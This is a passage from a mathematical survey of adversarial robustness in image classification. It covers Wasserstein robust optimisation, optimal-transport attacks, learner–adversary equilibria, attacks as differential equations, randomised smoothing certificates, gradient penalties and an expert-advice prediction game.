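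Bai and colleagues turned this formula into an attack and tried it on networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.7% under pointwise attacks and 45.5% under the W₂ attack. With a Euclidean budget of ½, the averages were 75.8% and 61.7%. The attack worked only with a loss that ignores images the network already misclassifies. With cross-entropy, accuracy under the maximum-norm W₂ attack was 61.3%, higher than under the pointwise attack, even though the W₂ adversary is in principle stronger.

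The same formula gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy a network keeps under attack. For one common architecture, it took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for a standard set of attacks. But Bai and colleagues derive it as a lower bound only in the limit of small budgets, and at a budget of 8/255 it exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks.

An average budget also allows visible changes to individual images. With 10,000 test images and a W₂ budget of ½, the adversary could use the whole budget to move one image by 50, when the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55. An average budget is therefore a better model of a shift in the data than of someone altering a single image.

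### Paying for distance

The penalised form is easier to compute. Write f(x) for the loss at x with the label held fixed, and let the cost be λ times the squared W₂ distance. Then

$$\sup_{\tilde\mu}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\mu}f-\lambda W_2^2(\mu,\tilde\mu)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{f(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big].$$

The squared distance W₂² is an infimum over couplings, and the minus sign turns it into a supremum. The adversary can therefore choose any coupling that starts from μ, which amounts to deciding where to send each input. No constraint links these decisions, so the adversary can send each input to the best point for that input.

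Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 along a line and λ = 2. If the adversary moves an input by s along the line, the loss rises by s and the penalty is 2s². The penalised loss therefore rises by s − 2s², which is largest at s = 0.25, where the loss rises by 0.25, the penalty is 0.125, and the net increase is 0.125.

By duality, the constrained problem is a search for the right price:

$$\sup_{W_2^2(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\mu}f=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\sup_{x'}\big\{f(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big\}.$$

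When the loss has slope 1, the penalised loss rises by 1/(4λ), so the adversary can raise the expected loss by up to √ρ, the minimum of λρ + 1/(4λ) over λ > 0. The minimum is at λ = 2 when ρ = 1/16, which is a W₂ radius of 0.25.

For a neural network, the inner maximisation usually has many local peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a condition that guarantees a single peak. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty term curves downwards by 2λ, so when λ is greater than L/2, their sum is strictly concave and gradient ascent quickly finds the unique best attack.

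A unique worst attack also makes the penalised loss differentiable in the network's weights, which adversarial training cannot take for granted. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on the penalised loss approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, up to an error from inexact attacks. A stationary point is not necessarily a minimum. They also prove a certificate. For a bounded loss, with high probability and for all networks in the family, all λ and all ρ at once, the worst expected loss within W₂² distance ρ of the true distribution is at most

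$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{x'}\big\{f(x')-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|^2\big\}+\text{a sampling error}.$$

The sampling error depends on the size of the family of networks, and Sinha and colleagues concede that this error may be too large for security-critical use.

The condition on λ also makes the adversary weak. At the best attack x′, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so the input has moved by the slope of the loss at x′ divided by 2λ. If λ is above L/2, this is less than the slope divided by L. For example, the loss sin(kx)/k has L = k and a slope that never exceeds 1, so the adversary can move an input by less than 1/k. The distance from a trough to the next crest is π/k, more than three times as far, so the adversary cannot move an input from one to the other.

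In an experiment on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues chose a penalty for which the inner problem was concave at 98% of the training images. Their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. They call the method a heuristic when the penalty is small. The guarantee also requires smooth activation functions. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst attack is NP-hard.

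### Optimal attacks do not waste distance

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) studies the penalties that practitioners want, which are far below L/2. It argues that no one can realistically satisfy the condition for a large network. Upper bounds on how fast the output of AlexNet, an early image classifier, can change already reach about 10⁶, and bounding how fast its gradient can change is generally harder.

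They start from a property that every optimal attack must have, however many peaks the loss has. Suppose an attack sends inputs x₁, …, x_k to x₁′, …, x_k′. If the adversary could lower the total squared distance by assigning the same destinations to the inputs differently, the attacked distribution and its expected loss would stay the same, and the penalty would fall. The original attack was therefore not optimal. An attack that leaves no room for such savings is cyclically monotone:

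$$\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2\le\sum_i\|x_{\sigma(i)}'-x_i\|^2\quad\text{for every permutation }\sigma .$$

The Monge gap of an attack is the average squared distance it moves the data, minus the smallest average squared distance that could produce the same shifted distribution. The attack's penalised loss is below the optimum by at least λ times this gap.

Practitioners usually run gradient ascent separately from each input. On a line, with small enough steps, the attacked inputs keep their order, so the result is cyclically monotone. In the plane, cyclical monotonicity can fail. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a loss with two hills, a low one on the right and a high one on the left. With λ = 3, ascent takes the input (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) on the low hill and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00) on the high one.

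| Attack | Total squared distance | Average penalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gradient ascent | 36.6 | 259 |
| Same destinations, swapped | 28.0 | 272 |
| Both inputs sent to (−3.96, −2.00) | 43.4 | 403 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting both inputs use the better hill, which the attack had found for only one of them. Cyclical monotonicity alone would not achieve this, because an attack that leaves every input in place is cyclically monotone but does no harm.

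Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, builds on this observation. It alternates between gradient ascent on a batch of inputs and a reassignment step, which gives each input whichever of the batch's current destinations maximises its penalised loss. After a final reassignment, the attack is cyclically monotone on the batch. If the inputs come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, the probability that the attack comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum tends to 1 as the batch grows. Each reassignment compares every input with every destination, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

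The other remedy uses the theorem that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the gradient, or a subgradient, of a convex function. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues represent that function by an input-convex neural network, whose weights between hidden layers are positive so that its output is convex in its input. They train this second network to attack the classifier, using its gradient to move the inputs. Whatever the network's weights, pairing the original inputs with the perturbed ones differently would not reduce the total squared distance moved. The network can also attack inputs outside the batch.

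### Results on images and a balancing task

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally, then for 50 more epochs with each robust method. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set that includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, and could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. The baselines included two entropy-regularised methods, in which the adversary samples attacks at random, favouring those with high loss.

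| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Training time relative to pointwise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% | – |
| Pointwise adversarial training | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% | 1 |
| Penalised DRO, separate ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Entropy-regularised, Sinkhorn | 90.0% | 49.6% | 79.4% | 9.5 |
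| Entropy-regularised, Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 91.0% | 50.4% | 81.1% | 9.7 |
| Unconstrained attack network | 89.5% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 16.8 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% | 5.5 |
| Input-convex attack network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% | 6.1 |

The comparison between the two attack networks is the most informative because they have the same depth and width. Requiring the attack to be cyclically monotone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 13 percentage points. But the Monge gap doesn't explain all the differences, because the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao method had the largest gap and was still the best baseline under AutoAttack.

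These results compare training methods on a small network, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art system. The networks that Bai and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Training against the worst-case shift also did not improve accuracy on every real shift. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs, ordinary training reached 87.1% and the input-convex method 82.6%.

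In a control experiment, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 steps, while the adversary changes the pole's mass and length during training. The heavier pole and the stronger gravity lay outside the training conditions. With λ = 1, the average number of steps before failure was:

| Training method | Original conditions | Heavier pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
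| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 158 |
| Penalised DRO, separate ascent | 342 | 279 | 238 |
| Entropy-regularised, Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 435 | 338 | 287 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 570 | 426 | 340 |
| Input-convex attack network | 829 | 725 | 473 |

The two new methods also ranked first and second at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. But the ordinary policy dropped the pole early even under the original conditions, so some of the gain may come from better training in general rather than from robustness to the shift.

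### The game between learner and adversary

Once the adversary chooses a distribution, one can treat robust training as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary wins whatever the learner loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If U(μ̃, f) is the expected loss minus the adversary's cost, then (μ̃\*, f\*) is an equilibrium when

$$U(\tilde\mu,f^*)\le U(\tilde\mu^*,f^*)\le U(\tilde\mu^*,f)\quad\text{for all }\tilde\mu\text{ and }f .$$

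At an equilibrium it doesn't matter who moves first. The adversary gains nothing from seeing the classifier before attacking, and the learner could not do better with another classifier even after seeing the attack.

Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Suppose there is one input, with label 1, and the learner can use only two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. The adversary's budget lets it move the input to a point a, which fools only f₁, or to a point b, which fools only f₂. If the learner commits to a classifier, the adversary can fool it. If the adversary commits to a or b, the learner can pick the classifier that is right there. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, the error is 50%, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The learner's coin toss helps only if the adversary has to attack before seeing the result.

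*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that a related game has no equilibrium without randomisation and that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. Bungert and colleagues' finding that randomising gains nothing with two classes is consistent with this, because it assumes a strict budget and a learner who can choose any region. In the example, such a learner would answer 1 at both a and b.

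*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that in general both players need to randomise. It proves that the game then has no duality gap, meaning that the order of play does not affect its value. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. In DRO the adversary randomises automatically, because a distribution can send half of an input's mass to one point and half to another.

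García Trillos and Jacobs discuss two ways to turn the learner's family of networks into a convex set. The learner can draw a network at random for each input, or average the networks' outputs to get a single deterministic function. If the loss is convex in the output, the loss of the average is at most the average loss, so the averaged model does at least as well as the random draw against any given attack. In both settings, Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem gives an equilibrium if the strategy spaces are suitably compact and the payoff is sufficiently continuous.

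### Looking for an equilibrium by ascent and descent

An existence theorem does not provide a way to find the equilibrium. The simplest method is for the learner to take small gradient steps that lower the payoff while the adversary takes small gradient steps that raise it. This can fail even when the learner controls a single number p, the adversary controls a single number q and the payoff is pq. The equilibrium is p = q = 0, but in continuous time the pair (p, q) circles this point at a constant distance, and only its average over time converges. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold after 1,000 steps.

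When the players randomise, the steps must take place in spaces of probability distributions. *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) approximates both players' distributions by particles. Each data point has several attacked copies and the learner has several sets of network weights, and each copy and each set carries a share of the probability. The copies move in the direction that increases the payoff, and the algorithm also shifts probability between copies of the same data point. Probability can therefore move from a poor local maximum to a distant better one without passing through the lower-payoff points between them. In response, the learner's particles move in the direction that decreases the payoff. The two distributions evolve according to a partial differential equation, so convergence can be studied mathematically.

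García Trillos and Jacobs call the convergence results for such schemes promising but far from complete. The guarantees depend on structure in the payoff, such as convexity for the learner and concavity for the adversary, that is missing when training a single network. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), several general algorithms for continuous games apply only to unconstrained spaces or manifolds, whereas the adversary's limited budget confines an attack to a ball. The learner also has to train many networks at once.

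### What a sample can guarantee

Wasserstein DRO can bound the expected loss on new data. If the true distribution lies within distance ε of the training sample, its expected loss is at most the worst expected loss in that neighbourhood. In high dimensions, however, extra data hardly reduce the required ε. The general bound that Bai and colleagues use shrinks like N^{−1/d} for N samples in d dimensions, the same rate as in Kim and Kwon's bound on the excess risk.

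One can get a better rate by keeping the adversary's budget fixed and asking only whether the sample and the population give similar optimal values. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove such a result. Let V be the lowest worst-case expected loss for the population and Vₙ the same quantity for a sample of n inputs. If the loss never exceeds β and has a bounded Lipschitz constant in the input, then

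$$\mathbb{P}\big(V-V_n\ge2D_n+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2},$$

and the same bound holds with V and Vₙ exchanged. Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the family of models. For β = 1, n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, the probability is at most 0.03%. The best model for the sample is also nearly the best for the population, with high probability.

Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only Wasserstein distances. Birrell and Shen's guarantees also cover soft budgets, which let the adversary move an input up to a distance δ without penalty and impose a growing penalty on longer moves. For classification, their guarantees cover adversaries who can also change how often each input appears, which makes training concentrate on the hardest cases. In experiments that Birrell and Shen cite, soft budgets and reweighting both improved adversarial training.

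The assumptions exclude the 0-1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary, so the theorem does not directly bound the error rate. They also require a bounded loss, which rules out cross-entropy unless it is capped. The theorem applies to a fixed family of classifiers, such as networks with the same architecture, whereas Kim and Kwon's central limit theorem concerns a learner who can choose any classifier. Under suitable assumptions, Dₙ tends to zero as the sample grows, but for a large network and a realistic sample size it may still be too large for the bound to be useful.

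## Attacks and defences as differential equations solved numerically

Attacks on neural networks usually increase the loss step by step, much as a numerical solver follows a differential equation. Several mathematicians have treated these attacks as numerical solvers and asked which equation they solve.

### The gradient-sign attack

Let g be the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the input x, with the label held fixed. For a small change δ,

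$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta=\ell(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

This is the adversary's problem from linear regression, with g in place of the weights. Under a maximum-norm budget each δᵢ can vary independently between −ε and ε, so the best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x)\big).$$

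The sign step raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a slope of 0.01 in each of its 3,072 entries. At a budget of 8/255, the sign step raises the loss by 0.96. Moving every entry by the same amount, up or down at random, typically changes the loss by only 0.02. With a Euclidean budget, a larger change to one entry leaves less for the others, and the best step is εg/‖g‖. García Trillos and Jacobs list both steps.

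A real loss bends, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide at the far side of the ball. The iterated version takes shorter steps of size τ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x^k+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big)\Big),$$

where Clip_ε brings any entry that has moved too far back to within ε of its original value.

### What happens as the steps shrink

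Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, identify the continuous motion behind this iteration. Let an input travel along a path u(t) with a speed of at most 1 in the maximum norm, always in a direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$u'(t)\in\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|v\|_\infty\le1}\ v\cdot\nabla\ell(u(t)).$$

This is a differential inclusion rather than an equation because several velocities may be equally good. If an entry of the gradient is zero, the matching entry of the velocity can be anything from −1 to 1. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for such a problem, picks an allowed velocity and keeps it for a time τ, which here produces the sign step. The original one-step attack is a single Euler step of length ε.

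A path of this kind is an ∞-curve of maximal slope, which satisfies

$$\|u'(t)\|\le1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\ell(u(t))\ \ge\ \|\nabla\ell(u(t))\|_* .$$

By the chain rule, the loss cannot rise faster than the speed times the dual norm of the gradient. The two conditions together therefore force equality, and the path moves at full speed in a direction of steepest ascent wherever the gradient is not zero. The symbol ∞ refers to the limit of a family of curves indexed by p. At p = 2 the curve is ordinary gradient flow, whose speed equals the slope, and as p grows the rule becomes an upper bound on speed. For the loss −x²/2 on a line, starting from x = 1, ordinary gradient flow follows e^{−t} and never reaches the peak at 0, while the ∞-curve follows 1 − t, reaches the peak at time 1 and stays there.

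The definition needs only a speed and a slope, so it also applies to a moving probability distribution. Weigand and colleagues prove that a distribution follows an ∞-curve in the infinity-Wasserstein distance exactly when almost every individual input follows the inclusion. If the motion stops at time ε, no input has moved further than the budget allows.

Their convergence theorem assumes a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz continuous. If a fixed time T is divided into n steps, then as n grows, some subsequence of the iterated attacks converges, at every time up to T, to an ∞-curve of maximal slope. The proof treats each sign step as maximising the linearised loss over the points within τ of the current position and within ε of the original input. In the maximum norm, both sets are boxes, so one can solve the problem entry by entry, and clipping the step gives a maximiser. The problem does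 not separate in this way for Euclidean balls, so stepping first and projecting afterwards can miss the best point. For other norms, the theorem therefore holds only up to time ε, before the path can leave the ball.

The whole sequence may not converge, because the limiting curve need not be unique. For example, if the loss in the plane is x₁, the paths (t, 0) and (t, t) both raise it at the maximum rate of 1. The theorem also does not cover networks with ReLU activations, because their kinks make the gradient discontinuous.

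Weigand and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small neural network that classifies points in the plane. With a budget of 0.2, they run the attack in steps of 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001, alongside a scheme that maximises the true loss, rather than its linear approximation, within each small step. The example shows how a single jump becomes a curve as the steps shrink, but it does not measure how strong the attack is on images.

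Smaller steps can even weaken an attack, because the curve stops at the first peak it reaches. Suppose the loss near an input at 0 is 2x + sin(2πx), up to a constant, and the budget is 1. The ∞-curve moves right and stops at x = 0.30, where this expression is 1.55. The one-step attack jumps over the dip beyond that peak and lands on x = 1, where the value is 2, the maximum over the ball. Convergence to the curve therefore does not guarantee that the attack finds the worst-case loss. For this reason, engineers often start the climb from several random points. Weigand and colleagues note that a random start makes the sign method resemble the Langevin algorithm, which mixes gradient steps with noise, and they suggest extending their theory in that direction.

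### An adversary that samples its attacks

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, build noise into the adversary from the start. Their adversary draws the perturbation ξ at random from the ε-ball, with a density that favours high losses:

$$\pi_\gamma(\xi)=\frac{e^{\gamma\,\ell(x+\xi)}}{\int_{\|\xi'\|\le\varepsilon}e^{\gamma\,\ell(x+\xi')}\,d\xi'} .$$

The learner minimises the average loss under this distribution. The name "Bayesian" comes from reading the formula as Bayes' theorem, with a uniform prior over the ball and a likelihood of e^{γℓ}. As γ tends to 0, the distribution approaches uniform noise over the ball. As γ tends to infinity, it concentrates on the worst perturbations, and the learner's problem becomes ordinary adversarial training.

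The required γ depends heavily on dimension. If the loss is linear with slope s in a single entry, the average rise is a fraction coth a − 1/a of the worst-case rise, where a = γεs. This fraction is 31% at a = 1 and 90% at a = 10. With a linear loss and the maximum norm, the entries of ξ are independent, so the same formula applies to each entry of an image. For the CIFAR-10 example with slopes of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, γ = 1 gives 0.01% of the worst-case rise and γ = 1,000 gives 10%. Reaching 90% requires γ to be about 32,000.

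The average over π_γ has a simple gradient in the network's weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(\ell,\nabla_\theta\ell\big).$$

The first term lowers the loss at the current attacks. The covariance appears because a change in the weights also changes which attacks the adversary prefers. Nobody can usually compute these averages exactly, so Ding and colleagues estimate them with N particles, each a candidate perturbation that moves by

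$$d\xi_t=\gamma\,\nabla_\xi\ell(x+\xi_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_t$$

and bounces back at the edge of the ball. Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. For fixed weights, the particles settle into the distribution π_γ. In Abram, as they call the method, the weights descend at the same time along the gradient estimated from the particles. The particles influence one another only through these shared weights.

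Two theorems support Abram. The first shows that, over a fixed time interval, Abram approaches a McKean–Vlasov equation as the number of particles N grows. In this equation, the weights depend on the full probability distribution of a particle instead of a finite sample. The expected squared error of the approximation is at most a constant times N^{−2/d} for inputs with d > 4 entries. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, halving that bound requires about 10¹¹⁸ times as many particles. The second theorem shows that the limiting equation converges exponentially fast to the best weights.

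The second theorem requires strong convexity in the weights, which Ding and colleagues concede is unrealistic for deep learning. It also requires the loss to have zero slope across the edge of the ball and the weights' motion to depend only weakly on the particle distribution. They verify these conditions for a modified linear-quadratic problem with bounded weights and a small budget. Together, the two theorems give no guarantee for a long run with a fixed number of particles, because the constant in the first grows exponentially with time.

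In their experiments, Ding and colleagues used 128 particles. One version applied all of them to a single image at a time, and another, which needed less computation, gave each particle its own image. The baseline was training with the one-step sign attack. The table gives test accuracy at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, Abram | MNIST, one image per particle | MNIST, sign training | CIFAR-10, one image per particle | CIFAR-10, sign training |
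|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 78.2% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 11.2% | 43.7% |
| Wasserstein attack | 86.3% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 58.0% | 55.3% |

The Bayesian method resists weak attacks and mostly fails against strong ones. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, which uses optimisation to search for small successful perturbations, accuracy was below 9% for both versions of the method and 63% for sign training. Attacks sampled by the Bayesian adversary barely changed accuracy on MNIST.

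The settings may explain much of this. Ding and colleagues trained with γ = 1. At this value, each step of their algorithm for single images adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.63 to every pixel, then projects the result back into a ball of radius 0.2. The training attacks were therefore close to random unless the gradient was very large. We can learn little from these results about a Bayesian adversary with a large γ, whose distribution is also harder to sample.

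### Randomised smoothing as a heat equation

Random noise is a poor attack but can be a useful defence when the classifier averages over it at prediction time. Let f(x) be 1 where an existing classifier gives a particular label and 0 elsewhere. Randomised smoothing replaces f by

$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}\,f(x+\sigma Z),$$

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and answers with the label whose p is highest. This is the solution of the heat equation

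$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\tfrac12\Delta u,\qquad u(x,0)=f(x),$$

at time t = σ². The sharp edge of the decision region plays the part of an abrupt jump in temperature, which the equation smooths out at once. A noise level of 0.5 runs it for a time of 0.25.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how far an adversary must move an input to change the smoothed answer. Hadi Salman and colleagues proved a bound on the slope of p the same year. Let φ again be the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function.

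1. Differentiating the Gaussian average in a unit direction e gives e·∇p = (1/σ) 𝔼[f(x + σZ) e·Z].
2. Among all functions f with values between 0 and 1 and the same average p, this is largest when f is 1 exactly where e·Z exceeds −Φ⁻¹(p). The expectation then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so ‖∇p‖ is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
3. Let a(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)). The gradient of a is ∇p/φ(a), whose length is at most 1/σ. Moving the input by a distance r therefore lowers a by at most r/σ.
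4. The label stays on top as long as p is above ½, which means a is above 0.

The answer is therefore the same everywhere within the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. Bounding the slope of p everywhere by its maximum, 1/(σ√(2π)), would give a radius of only 0.50. When the competing label takes all the remaining probability, no radius larger than R can be guaranteed from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary at distance R has the same p.

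The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to a network of any size. But p is an average that we have to estimate by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius is 1.91. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, but that label may be wrong.

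Smoothing also changes the decision region. In the plane, a disc of radius r keeps its label at the centre only if r is above 1.18σ, so at σ = 0.5 every isolated disc with a radius below 0.59 vanishes. Repeatedly blurring a region and keeping the points where the blurred value exceeds ½ is a standard numerical scheme for mean curvature flow, which also arose from iterated adversarial training. In high dimensions, even larger regions vanish. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in the Euclidean norm, so an isolated ball would need a radius of about 28 to survive. The underlying network has to recognise very noisy images, so engineers usually train it on them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

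The maximum norm is less favourable. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest maximum-norm ball that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.64 has radius 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is nearly three times as large.

### Penalising the gradient by finite differences

Smoothing flattens a classifier after training. One can also ask for flatness during training. For a small budget, the worst loss in the ball is approximately

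$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_* ,$$

so the learner could skip the search for an attack and penalise the input gradient. García Trillos and Jacobs note that explicit smoothness penalties have a long record in inverse problems, where they limit the effect of noisy measurements. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun tried such a penalty on neural networks in the early 1990s. The obstacle is computational. To reduce the penalty, training needs the derivative with respect to the weights of a derivative with respect to the input, and computing this for a large network is slow.

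Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman avoided the second derivative in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019). For a Euclidean budget, their method computes the input gradient once, divides it by its length to get a direction d, and then treats d as fixed. The penalty is the squared finite difference

$$\Big(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\Big)^2\approx\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2^2 .$$

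Both terms in the numerator are ordinary losses, so standard training software can differentiate them with respect to the weights. Holding d fixed introduces no first-order error, because d is the direction of steepest ascent and turning it slightly would not change the slope to first order. Finlay and Oberman used this method to train a robust ImageNet network in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and they found it competitive with the adversarial training methods of the time.

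The two approaches are closer than they look. Take the finite difference without the square, give it weight ε and set h = ε. The objective becomes

$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\ell(x+\varepsilon d)-\ell(x)}{\varepsilon}=\ell(x+\varepsilon d),$$

which is adversarial training with a one-step attack. In the maximum norm, d is the vector of signs.

A small gradient at x protects the input only if the gradient stays small nearby. Finlay and Oberman quantified this with bounds for individual images. Suppose the gradient has length s at x and changes by at most C per unit of distance. After a move of length r, the loss is at most ℓ(x) + sr + Cr²/2. With cross-entropy, the classification is certainly correct while the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss at x is 0.1 and C is 1, reducing s from 0.5 to 0.1 extends the guaranteed distance from 0.70 to 0.99. Reducing s further helps little,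 because the curvature term then dominates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise curvature during training, estimating it from finite differences of gradients.

For ReLU networks no finite C exists, which may be part of why gradient penalties long seemed weaker than adversarial training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba found that the penalty's effectiveness depends critically on smooth activation functions. Modern vision transformers with smooth activations reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet when trained with the penalty, compared with 56% for a leading form of adversarial training, and the penalty used about 60% as much computation.

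### A prediction game with a different adversary

The special issue that Bungert and colleagues edited also contains *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* (Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir, 2024), in which an adversary decides in each round which of n experts will be right. Like adversarial training, this problem has a min-max structure and a limiting differential equation. But the adversary never perturbs an input, and the paper's results do not apply to the robustness of image classifiers.

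In each round the player chooses an expert to follow, possibly at random, while the adversary chooses which experts will be correct. The player gains 1 if the chosen expert is correct. The regret xᵢ is the number of times expert i has been correct minus the player's total gain. After every round the game ends with probability δ. The player wants the largest regret at the end to be small, and the adversary wants it to be large.

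Let U(x) be the expected final regret from position x under optimal play. A game lasts 1/δ rounds on average, and regrets typically grow like the square root of that number, so one studies u(x) = √δ U(x/√δ), in which a round moves the regrets by steps of size h = √δ. Suppose the adversary picks a vector v of zeros and ones and, with probability ½ each, makes either the experts marked 1 right or those marked 0. Whichever expert the player follows, the expected gain is ½. Adding the same amount to every regret adds that amount to u. The expected value of u after the round is therefore

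$$\tfrac12\big(u(x+hv)+u(x-hv)\big)\approx u(x)+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,v^{\top}\nabla^2u(x)\,v .$$

The game stops with probability δ and otherwise continues from there. Keeping terms of order δ and letting the adversary choose the best v gives the equation

$$u(x)-\tfrac12\max_{v\in\{0,1\}^n}v^{\top}\nabla^2u(x)\,v=\max_i x_i .$$

Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn proved that the rescaled game converges to the solution u of the differential equation. This solution also determines the strategies. The player follows expert i with probability ∂u/∂xᵢ, and the adversary uses a v that attains the maximum.

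With two experts and x₁ ≥ x₂, the solution is x₁ + e^{−√2(x₁−x₂)}/(2√2). Exact values at a tie are now available for up to five experts:

| Experts | u at a tie | Expected regret when games average 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 61 |

For larger n, Calder and colleagues solved the equation on a grid. They replaced the second derivative in direction v by (u(x + hv) − 2u(x) + u(x − hv))/h², where h is now the grid spacing, and iterated until the equation held to within a small tolerance. The scheme converges because it is monotone, meaning that raising the values at neighbouring points never lowers the computed value at x. They also proved that errors at the edge of a large box have little effect deep inside it.

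A full grid would be far too large, but two symmetries shrink it. Adding a constant to all regrets changes u in a known way, so one expert's regret can be fixed at 0. The order of the experts does not matter, so only positions with x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 need to be stored. For seven experts on a box from −5 to 5 with a spacing of 0.1, the first symmetry leaves about 10¹² points and the second reduces them to 32 million. With these reductions, the computations reached ten experts.

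The computations concerned a strategy called COMB, which ranks the experts by regret and advances either the odd ranks or the even ranks, each with probability ½. Nick Gravin, Yuval Peres and Balasubramanian Sivan had conjectured that it is asymptotically optimal for any number of experts. Calder and colleagues instead arrived at three conjectures about strategies that apply one fixed pattern at every position:

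- COMB is optimal only for up to four experts.
- For five experts, the only optimal pattern is 10100, which sets the first and third ranks against the other three.
- For six or more experts, no fixed pattern is optimal.

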